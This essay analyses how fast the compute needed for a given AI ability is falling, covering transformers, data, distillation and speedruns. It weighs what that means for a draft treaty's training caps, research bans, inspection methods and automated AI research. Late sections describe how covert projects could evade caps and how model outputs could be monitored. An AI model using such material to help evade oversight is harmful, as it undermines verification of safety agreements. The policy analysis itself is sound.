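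Gundlach and colleagues found most of the savings in the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what came before. A transformer can use every earlier token directly. They trained both designs at a range of sizes, using between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP per run. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16.

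The curves they fitted to these runs have the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

where L is the loss, 1.9 is the loss that no model can get below on this text, C is the training compute and A is a constant. The exponent a is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, which is roughly 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

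The other large gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers split compute between model size and training data. Under a 2020 rule named after the researcher Jared Kaplan, they spent most of any extra compute on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training data only as C^0.27, where C is compute. Under the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, the two grow at about the same pace. The older rule wasted little compute in the small runs that Kaplan's team based it on, but it wasted more and more as runs got bigger.

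The move from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla correction are both scale-dependent innovations, meaning methods whose compute savings grow with the size of the training run. The total gain over the LSTM, extrapolated to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, is 21,400×. Transformers account for 846× of this and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10×, which leaves about 2.5× for everything else. The two changes make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is the usual way to divide up gains that multiply. For 2012 to 2023 alone, the total was 6,930×, or 2.23× a year. A revised version of the paper lowers that figure to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year.

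Small runs gained far less. In a follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Gundlach estimated that runs of about 10^18 FLOP gained 155× over the same eleven years, or 1.58× a year.

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate depend on the model used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same modern transformer every year, only larger, using a mixture-of-experts design, which activates just part of the model for each token. The developer's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs grow, but the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×. The algorithm hasn't changed, so a project that a cap holds at a fixed amount of compute would see no improvement.

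### A long extrapolation

Anson Ho, whose estimate the paper set out to explain, wrote for Epoch AI that the results lend "quite a bit of weight" to the idea that the savings depend on scale, but he was less happy with the extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP. The largest experiments used 10^18 FLOP, and the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17, so the curves are extended by at least five orders of magnitude.

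A small error in slope becomes a large one over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the result they had measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or from about 1.75× to 2.6× a year. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case. The effect of uneven tuning is harder to check. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so the LSTM might do better than these curves suggest if its settings were equally good.

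Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data or post-training. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a 10× increase in pre-training compute, but that move came after the period they studied. A critic pointed out online that they had tested six inventions when the field had produced more than forty, including many in recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Gundlach replied that these came after mid-2023, where the study stops. That is a fair defence, but it means the paper can't explain the rapid catch-up progress since then.

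### Better data

The main rival explanation is that models now learn from better data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argued that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading about where the gains come from. Developers trained early language models on lightly filtered web pages. They now select and rewrite text, pay experts to produce it, and generate it with other models. One supplier of such data, Surge AI, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, according to Epoch AI.

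In September, Patel and Han tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They collected a published training recipe and a public dataset for each of seven dates between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because loss isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different texts. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12× gain, while moving from the GPT-2 recipe to a 2025 recipe gave 3.7×.

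Using the newest recipe and the newest data together gave savings of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44×, so the two savings seem to overlap a good deal. The results depend on the chosen datasets, the questions and how well each recipe was tuned, and Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars.

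Better data filtering may help small training runs more than large ones, the opposite of the transformer's pattern. Patel and Han explain the data gains by noting that a small model has little capacity, so filling it with carefully chosen text helps a lot. A very large model can absorb mediocre text as well, and strict filtering may leave it with so little material that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. They did not test this at larger scales, and filtering can't keep yielding gains indefinitely, because most of their datasets are selections from the same scrape of the web.

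Gundlach is less convinced that the quality of the text made the difference. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, he looked at modern copies of GPT-2 that match the original's score on a common-sense test with a tenth to a third of the training tokens. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on about ten passes through a small collection of text, while the copies were trained on one pass through a larger collection. He suspects that better text alone accounted for a 2× to 4× saving, and that the rest came from using data more sensibly. Both are equally helpful to someone trying to train a model under a cap, because the better datasets and the advice on using them are public.

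### Distillation

The largest savings from data come from distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". Ordinary text shows a model only which word came next, while a teacher can supply the probability of every possible next word, or a step-by-step solution. The student therefore learns as much from fewer examples.

DistilBERT, an early demonstration of distillation, was a smaller model trained to imitate the language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, which Epoch AI counts as a saving of thirty to forty times. Total compute didn't fall, because BERT had to be trained first, and the two runs together took 103% of BERT's training compute. But estimates of training compute usually count only the smaller model's run, and so would a cap that applied to each run separately.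 A project also gets the full saving if it can imitate an existing model without having to train that model itself.

The savings from distillation are limited because it reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't by itself produce new ones. Ho gives the example of a field whose largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. Distillation can let smaller runs reach that model's abilities, but it doesn't let another run of 10^25 FLOP surpass them.

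It is less clear whether distillation can explain a steady yearly fall. One reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argued that distillation is a one-off gain, because once every small model is distilled, small and large models should improve at the same pace. Byrnes answered that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size. A model with 40 billion parameters trained by a newer teacher might match one with 100 billion trained by an older one, so the size needed for a given ability keeps falling. I agree, though this will continue only if the teachers keep improving.

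Ho thinks data and distillation account for much of the recent gain but isn't sure the numbers support this. Some studies tried to leave out distilled models and still found very fast progress.

### Byrnes's breakdown

In the February 2026 version of his essay, Byrnes tried to break down all the gains since the transformer. He wrote as an outsider who had never trained a language model, and he revised the essay heavily after criticism.

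He credits changes to the learning algorithm itself with about 10× since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. Mixture-of-experts designs account for 2× or 3× of that, and many smaller improvements account for the rest. He groups methods that let models handle long texts separately. He thinks they are important but couldn't quantify their effect.

Other savings come from optimising for particular chips and training set-ups. This might speed up a careless first version by 20×, but the gains are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. Much of this work only keeps performance from dropping as clusters grow. A commenter listed large runs from 2019 to 2025 that reached between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed, a difference of less than 2×.

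Byrnes also includes better data, including distillation, but gives no overall figure. He keeps reasoning training and similar post-training methods separate because he doesn't think "efficiency" describes them well. Another commenter objected that these methods let a small model do what once took a much larger one. The commenter's definition, which counts such methods as efficiency gains, is the useful one for a compute cap, because the cap fails if a permitted run produces the dangerous ability by any method.

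As a check, Byrnes used the cost of reproducing GPT-2. OpenAI trained the original in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported beating the original's score on a set of 22 tests after about three hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

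Byrnes suggests 6× for cheaper hardware, 5× for better learning algorithms, 2.5× for code optimisations and 8× for better data. These guesses multiply to 600×, and he says he didn't check them in detail. Cheaper hardware and code optimisations don't reduce the number of FLOP a training run uses, so they don't help anyone stay under a cap. The factors for learning algorithms and data multiply to 40×, or about 1.7× a year.

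The record has kept falling. The leaderboard for nanochat, the program Karpathy used, lists a time of 2.91 hours a few days later. A machine-written summary from June, lzwjava's *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (2026), gives 1.65 hours. That would mean the time had almost halved in just over four months, though this is weak evidence for a trend.

### The race to train a small GPT-2

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a better-documented contest, entrants train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100s until its loss on a standard collection of text falls to 3.28. They can change the model's design and the training procedure, but not the hardware, the data or the target.

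The starting time for the NanoGPT speedrun was 45 minutes in May 2024. Contestants had cut it to 3 minutes by January 2025, and it stayed there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months (*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*). By 2026 they had reached 79.7 seconds. Recursive's AI research system then cut the time to 77.5 seconds in June (BestHub, *Recursive AI's First Results*). At the hourly price Karpathy paid, the cost of a run fell from about $18 to about 50 cents.

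People discovered less than the 35-fold improvement suggests. METR (2026) traced the ideas behind the first 77 records, which together gave a speed-up of 31×. Techniques taken directly from published work contributed 6.7×, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest only 1.6×. Much of the early progress came from bringing an outdated starting point up to the standard of 2024.

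Gains became much harder to find after that, but they have not obviously shrunk since. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each 1% improvement took about $200 of human labour up to the nineteenth record and about $2,500, or 16 hours, from then on. The later figure stayed roughly constant while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Two leading contestants said that the remaining ideas were harder to find, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. The labour figures are rough because they come from interviews about six records and from an AI judge that underestimated the hours for those six by more than a third. The training times are more reliable, and they fell by a factor of about 1.8 a year between January 2025 and June 2026.

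Gundlach found that almost all of the speed-up came from using fewer FLOP, with only about 1.1× from running the same operations faster. He combined the contest results with earlier copies of GPT-2 and estimated a gain of 1.6× a year since 2019 with model size and data held fixed, or about 2.2× a year if better data and better use of data are included.

He saw no strong link between these gains and model size. They were about the same for models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger for the smaller ones. The contest's organiser, Keller Jordan, expects some of the tricks to fail at larger sizes, but others clearly still work. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that a contestant introduced in the third record, has since been used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

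| Evidence | Period | Size of run | Gains included | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | About 10^18 FLOP | Algorithms | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Frontier of 2023, extrapolated | Algorithms | 2.1× to 2.2× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 10^19 FLOP | Algorithms and data | 1.6× |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 2019–2026 | Small GPT-2 | Algorithms | 1.6× |
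| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 2019–2026 | Small GPT-2 | Algorithms and data | 2.2× |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2019–2026 | Large GPT-2 | Algorithms and data | 1.7× |

### What a small project could expect

These rates are far below the 10× to 16× a year that studies of catch-up progress have found since 2023. Scale-dependent innovations can't account for the difference. Their advantage over old methods increases as runs grow, but once everyone has adopted them, they do not keep reducing the compute needed for a fixed ability. By 2023 the leading developers were already all training transformers and knew the Chinchilla rule.

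For example, both of the Qwen models that Scher compared are transformers, and the newer one has an elevenfold saving. If its mixture-of-experts design accounts for 2× or 3× of that, about 4× to 5× remains. Better data, distillation and reasoning training are the most likely sources of the rest, and the small experiments leave out most of these. Ho notes that frontier models also became more capable over the year before his article without much growth in training compute.

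The runs in these experiments are also much smaller than what a treaty inspector would call small. The largest run Patel and Han tried used 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can do in about ten minutes. A run just under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP is larger than the 2 × 10^23 FLOP to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so it would already get nearly all the benefit of the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Scale dependence would limit such a project only if the next important inventions help mainly in still larger runs.

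If the compute that small actors need for a given ability falls by only 1.6× a year, a fixed limit would lose its effect on them slowly, because a hundredfold fall would take almost ten years. If better data and distillation drive the gains, and small projects can obtain both, a rate of 10× a year would bring the same fall in two years. The evidence since 2023 favours the faster rate for abilities that an available model already has. For abilities that no model has reached, the slower rates are probably a better guide.

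## Would efficiency keep improving if large training runs were banned?

All the measured rates of efficiency improvement come from years when developers got more compute every year and researchers could publish, copy and test almost anything. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6× in a single recent year. A ban on large training runs, or on research itself, would change those conditions. If better methods then arrived more slowly, a fixed limit would last longer than a rate of 10× a year suggests.

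A cap on the size of a training run limits research less than one might expect. A company that had planned to spend 10^26 FLOP on one model could instead do a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP, or 100,000 runs of 10^21. If good ideas come from small runs, the cap leaves researchers plenty of compute to find them and gives developers a new reason to look for them.

### How much compute inventions have needed

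*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training methods that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each method, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). Where a paper gave too little detail, he sometimes got the figures from its authors.

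The last column below shows how long sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would take to repeat the experiments. It assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues do.

| Method | What it does | Total FLOP | Chips used (TFLOP/s) | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 | 9 minutes |
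| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 85 | 40 minutes |
| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 | 18 minutes |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps values inside the network stable | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 | 2.3 hours |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads a model's memory over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 | Needs about fifty H100s |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Runs a central step of the transformer faster | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 10.5 hours |

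ZeRO is one of nine methods that took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of the nine do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can test them without training a whole model, though the tests may require many chips at once.

Barnett then counted how many of the methods researchers could still have developed under two kinds of cap, one on the total FLOP an actor may use in a given period and one on the number of chips an actor may own. The first is much stricter than a limit on a single run. Researchers could have developed about half the methods under a cap at GPT-2's training compute, roughly 10^21 FLOP, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The draft treaty's limits for unmonitored work, sixteen H100s and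 10^22 FLOP per run, are looser than both caps, which is one reason the treaty also bans the research.

Newer methods have taken more compute to develop. Among methods that used more than negligible compute, total FLOP grew by 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×), and the combined speed of the chips used grew by 2.14× a year (1.44× to 2.76×). Computing speed per dollar rose by only about 1.3× a year, so spending must also have grown by roughly 1.6× a year. If these trends continue to 2028, the median new method will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress.

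The compute used in experiments may have grown for either of two reasons, which lead to different forecasts. Ideas that can be tested with little compute may be running out, in which case a cap would slow progress more every year. Or researchers may simply use whatever chips they have. Barnett found that experiments used more FLOP where more hardware was available, which at least partly supports the second explanation. If that explanation is right, researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones sooner, and concentrate on methods that help small models. Those methods would weaken the cap because they would also help anyone trying to evade it.

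Gaps in the study make research appear to need less computing power than it does. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and Barnett did not count the earlier work each method built on or the later tests at large scale. He also had no access to methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep private, and he left out post-training. The study also counts every method equally, though half of the methods need not provide half of the savings. Here that probably makes the caps look more effective than they would have been, because the transformer, which accounts for most of the savings up to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, was among the methods that took the least computing power to develop.

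### Whether small experiments are enough

The main reason to expect a larger slowdown is that an idea that works in a small model often fails in a big one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites two senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who have described testing ideas at increasing scale to find the few worth keeping. Some of the most valuable methods also save more compute as runs grow, so small tests understate their value. Testing whether such a method works at the frontier takes a lot of chips, which are easier to detect than a few.

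This argument is sound for the frontier but much weaker for training under a cap. The mistaken 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, for instance, would hardly have hurt a developer confined to small runs. Someone planning to train at 10^24 FLOP needs tests at perhaps 10^23 and doesn't need to know what happens at 10^26. A test at 10^23 would take 1,000 hidden H100s a little over a day and sixteen H100s about ten weeks, so the need for larger tests would slow the smallest projects a lot and a well-funded state project very little.

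A cap would probably hurt distillation more, because distillation keeps yielding gains only while the strongest models keep improving. Under a cap, those models would stop improving, and once small models had learned what they could from them, further gains would have to come from other sources.

Nobody has measured how much of the progress in algorithms depends on growth in hardware. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, guessed in 2026 that about half of it does. Another participant in that discussion used a forecasting model to test what would happen if compute for both training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027. In the model, an AI that could do all of a laboratory's programming arrived in 2039 instead of 2030, and software progress was on average about half as fast as it would have been without the freeze. When growth stopped at the start of 2029 instead,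 that AI still arrived in March 2031, because laboratories would keep the chips they already had.

Halving the pace of progress would reduce efficiency gains from 10× a year to about 3.2×, because each year would bring only six months' worth of progress at the old pace. But the forecast assumes a freeze on all growth in compute, including compute for small experiments. A cap only on the size of training runs would slow research less.

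### The case for restricting research

If a cap can't stop the methods from improving, the remaining option is to restrict the people who improve them. Scher and colleagues give reasons for doing so beyond the steady yearly fall in the compute needed. Officials can watch a steady fall shrink their margin, but a sudden jump would give them no such warning. By one estimate they cite, the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which at 3× a year is nearly two years of progress from one invention. They also worry about alternatives to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which current AI relies, because such an approach might need so little compute that no cap could stop it.

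They hope a ban could be enforced because so few people can do the work. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, though counting every software engineer would bring the number to tens of millions. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that a government that recruited many of the best researchers into a secret programme would have trouble hiding their absence.

Scher's paper describes 28 ways to check compliance and ranks them informally by cost and benefit. To find secret projects, he relies most on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. The American securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could copy that scheme and add asylum for the informant's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers, run sting operations and search buildings at short notice.

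Known AI companies would face closer supervision. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI companies could have them too. An AI system could scan a company's code and show inspectors only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Companies might also have to register their research plans before starting work.

Controls on chips can also help enforce the research ban. A secret team with a few chips may discover a better algorithm, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of it. If inspectors review the code for every training run in the monitored data centres, they would notice the unfamiliar method and detect the team. The team could still use the algorithm on hidden chips, so this check depends on how well those chips can be found.

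The weaknesses are serious. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s, and clusters of that size were enough for about half of the methods in Barnett's study. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand inspections of one another at short notice, but no member has ever done so. Better training data is especially hard to police, because the techniques for proving what data a developer used aren't ready, and a treaty would first have to define which improvements are forbidden. Better data and distillation probably account for much of the recent fall in the compute needed, so a ban that covered only algorithms would miss much of the problem. Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be.

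He expects a ban to discourage most people even if enforcement is imperfect, because companies and investors usually obey the law and the work would become stigmatized. He guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

The effect on efficiency depends on how research responds to effort. Suppose that

a' = a^(s^λ)

where a is the yearly efficiency factor before the ban, a' is the factor after it, s is the share of effort that remains, and λ measures how strongly progress depends on effort. If progress is proportional to effort, λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results.

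If a is 10 and a tenth of the effort remains, the compute needed would fall by 1.26× a year with λ at 1 and by 2.1× a year with λ at 0.5. If a hundredth remains, those factors drop to 1.02× and 1.26×. Even an imperfectly enforced ban could therefore help a great deal if Scher's guess is about right and the remaining researchers are no better than average. But they may well be better than average, because a state that broke the ban would choose its researchers carefully.

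### Objections to restricting research

A different design has the same aim but makes research public. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed slowing AI so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the group's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the slowdown. Under the plan, the United States and China would regulate development jointly and see each other's research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this sharing of research, which could help the two governments learn which lines of work are dangerous and agree to stop them.

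In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic doubted that governments could manage this. In his example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics notice that its model seems smarter, though the benchmarks hardly change. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. No head of government wants to start a diplomatic crisis over such a small improvement. He thought such a system could slow progress by a factor of two at most, which would turn 10× a year into 3.2×. He trusted controls on chips, factories and lithography machines more, because officials can find and count physical objects.

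The story is invented, but it fits what researchers have found about efficiency. Many of the gains come from better data and small improvements that add up, and few would look alarming to a regulator at first. The draft treaty would instead ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable. This might avoid some of these case-by-case arguments, though officials would still have to decide what the ban covers. It is also much harder to get governments to accept such a ban.

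A treaty can't get the full benefits of both openness and secrecy. If every laboratory publishes its methods, a covert project can use them without having to develop them itself, and another commenter warned that people could use new techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. Secrecy would keep methods from spreading, at least for a while, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous AI is or whether a company's safety claims hold up. A member of the AI Futures Project named this as one drawback of banning researchers from sharing ideas, but was open to such a ban if the political will appeared.

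Critics have also called the proposals a step towards a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects that charge against Plan A's register of AI chips. The defence is reasonable for chips, since few people own a data centre, but it is weaker for a regime that interviews scientists and puts monitoring software on their computers. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

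Society would also lose whatever more capable general models would have done for medicine or science, though the draft treaty exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars and keeps existing models in use. Scher and colleagues accept that loss because they think the alternative carries a substantial risk of human extinction. Someone who considers the risk small, or thinks researchers can manage it as they go, will find the loss far too great.

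### Can societies simply choose to stop?

Adam Scholl, a contributor to LessWrong, thinks it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop. He supports banning AI data centres or powerful chips because AI training is so inefficient today that fairly mild controls, about as intrusive as international nuclear inspections, could delay superintelligence by years or even decades. But he expects somebody to build it eventually unless governments adopt far more invasive controls.

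Habryka replied that this argument treats progress in chips and algorithms as inevitable. He said societies can stop making better chips if they are about to become too powerful, and can stop research on efficient algorithms if it would soon let anyone do dangerous training. He thought it would be more than a hundred years before societies had to choose between total surveillance and letting the technology advance. In the meantime, governments could require that AI chips priced above $1,000 run only approved code, as phones and game consoles already do. He was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough, and that independent researchers would not soon reach a dangerous level without it.

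Others thought Habryka underestimated the difficulty. One pointed out that training doesn't have to fit on a laptop to escape control. Hardware a hundred or a thousand times as powerful would still barely count as a data centre, and at current rates of progress it might be able to train models better than today's within 10 to 15 years. Habryka agreed with the arithmetic but said it depended on the progress he wanted to stop. Another participant doubted the nuclear precedent. Scientists can freely publish basic work on lasers that might eventually make enriching uranium much cheaper, and the authorities seem to step in only when somebody starts building an enrichment system.

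Nick Tarleton objected that a rule about approved code would affect far more people than nuclear controls do. Phone and console makers choose their own restrictions, and anyone who dislikes those limits can buy an ordinary computer. He conceded that the rule would change little if unrestricted general-purpose processors stayed on sale.

Tarleton also pointed out that the dispute depends on whether finding a method that lets one computer train a dangerous AI would take years of expensive experiments. Habryka seemed to assume it would, while Scholl expected that somebody could find one without them. Tarleton himself thought that theoretical work alone could produce a much more efficient approach. If the experiments are necessary, a society can stop most of the progress by shutting down the large laboratories. If they aren't, it would have to control what individuals think about and tell each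 other. The record supports Habryka's view for the near future, because the known efficiency gains came from a large, well-funded field, even where the decisive experiments were small. But it doesn't rule out a discovery made without expensive experiments, and a limit meant to last for decades would have to withstand that possibility the whole time.

### When AI systems do the research

Both the research ban and Habryka's argument assume that progress needs people, which is becoming less true. In June 2026 Scher wrote that the leading companies were working to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, though humans remained important. He expected that to change substantially within several years. By the time a treaty came into force, AI systems might do a large share of AI research, or all of it.

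In June, an AI research system improved the NanoGPT speedrun record by nearly 3%. METR estimates that each 1% takes 16 hours of human work, so a skilled person would have needed about 45 hours. The result shows that AI can find efficiency gains in a narrow task with a clear score, but not that it can invent an architecture as important as the transformer.

Automating AI research might make progress accelerate on its own. A more efficient algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, and they find the next improvement sooner. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the one before. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents a model in which the first effect is stronger, so progress accelerates. The first AI systems able to automate AI development fully could then produce dramatically more advanced ones within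 months, without any additional chips.

Forethought considers two obstacles to further efficiency gains. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of models may take months. Forethought argues that both obstacles shrink as research advances, because better algorithms mean that experiments and training runs need less computing power.

Adding more AI workers also brings diminishing returns. A thousand copies can write code in parallel, but they still have to wait for experiments to finish. The forecasting model from the LessWrong discussion assumes that a hundred times as much programming labour only doubles research effort, and that the most it can ever add is a fifteenfold increase. Scher notes that researchers disagree about how severe the shortage of compute would be, and that the public evidence doesn't settle it.

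A treaty would make the shortage worse for anyone who broke it. Sixteen H100s could run a set of experiments totalling 10^21 FLOP, around the middle of Barnett's list, in about 17 hours, or about 500 such sets in a year. But chips that run experiments can't run AI researchers at the same time, so a small covert project would have to divide its chips between the two. The same chips may also support more AI workers than their computing speed would imply. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×. A treaty limit measured only in H100-equivalents of computing speed would not account for that difference.

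Automating research also defeats many methods of checking compliance. A covert project now needs both experts and chips, but once AI systems can do the research it needs only chips, which leaves fewer people to interview and fewer who might inform on it. These systems are easy to copy, and the smaller ones could run on consumer hardware. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective once AI can do their work.

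Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could scan all output from models in declared data centres for signs of forbidden research, or allow chips to run only approved models. Scher also suggests keeping new models bad at this research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. None of these measures would cover a hidden data centre, and they would come too late if a capable model had already spread.

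### Three rates for a capped world

The OECD's review of expert opinion and evidence, *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), found that AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030. Progress in efficiency under a cap is similarly uncertain and depends heavily on what happens to research.

| What happens to research | Yearly fall in compute needed | Plausible range | Halving time at the central rate |
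|---|---|---|---|
| It continues freely under the cap | 10× | 3× to 20× | 3.6 months |
| It slows under restrictions | 2× | 1.3× to 3× | 12 months |
| It accelerates through automation | 100× | Above 20×, with no known ceiling | 1.8 months |

The rate for free research is the measured one, and the low end of its range covers the possibility that a cap also halves the pace. The rate for restricted research assumes that a tenth of the effort remains and that progress responds weakly to effort. Its upper end is close to the critic's view that regulators could at most halve the pace. The rate for accelerating research, 100× a year, is what 10× a year becomes if research goes twice as fast. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and Forethought's argument allows for much faster progress.

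All three rates apply to abilities that some model already has. The difference between existing and new abilities matters most while research is unrestricted, because distillation and imitation then contribute a large share of the efficiency gains.

These conditions may not last for the life of a treaty. Restrictions might hold efficiency gains to 2× a year while research depends on people, but a covert project with enough hidden chips and an AI capable of doing the research could then improve efficiency much faster. Inspectors would have little chance of noticing the change, because the first sign might be a model more capable than the compute they knew about should have allowed.

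## What do cheaper chips, consumer graphics cards and distributed training add?

Cheaper chips, fast consumer graphics cards and distributed training increase the compute that an unmonitored actor can gather, but they help some actors more than others. A group with plenty of money but no supplier gains nothing from lower prices, and a group that already owns a large, well-hidden data centre has little reason to spread its work over many small ones.

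### Cheaper chips

Hardware price-performance is the computing speed a buyer gets per dollar. Researchers have often estimated that it grows about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) still used that figure in May. A newer estimate from Epoch AI is 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. To get this figure, Epoch AI divided the combined speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. At 49% a year, the speed a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years.

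The growth was uneven, with price-performance rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years of data with one big change of generation are too little to establish a reliable trend, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, which is also about 49% a year if nine years separate the two.

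These prices are for the chips alone, without servers or buildings, and the speeds are theoretical peaks. A covert buyer would probably pay more, but a constant mark-up raises the cost of a project without changing how fast that cost falls.

For an actor limited by money, cheaper chips multiply the effect of better algorithms. If a is the yearly efficiency factor and h is the yearly growth in price-performance, the chips needed to reach a given capability in a fixed time cost

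cost after t years = cost today / (a × h)^t

If a is 10 and h is 1.49, the cost falls by a factor of about 15 each year. For an actor limited by the number of H100-equivalents it can hide, h doesn't matter, because a lower price doesn't make a cluster of a given speed easier to conceal.

For example, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 1,000 H100s about four months, and the chips cost about $26 million at 2025 prices. The table shows what it would take to reach the same capability two years later, again with four months of training.

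| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100-equivalents needed | Cost at 2025 prices | Cost if chips also get cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $26 million | $11.7 million |
| 2× | 250 | $6.5 million | $2.9 million |
| 3× | 111 | $2.9 million | $1.3 million |
| 10× | 10 | $260,000 | $117,000 |

Chip prices don't affect the second column, which is the one that matters to inspectors searching for clusters. If efficiency improves 10× a year, cheaper chips account for only about 15% of the total fall in cost, measured on a logarithmic scale. If restrictions on research held efficiency gains to 2× a year, the share would be 37%, so the draft treaty's ban on developing better AI chips would matter more.

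A limit that counts physical chips would weaken as each chip got faster. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that speed in 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 36% a year. After five years at that rate, 16 new chips would do the work of 74 of today's. A limit set in H100-equivalents avoids this problem.

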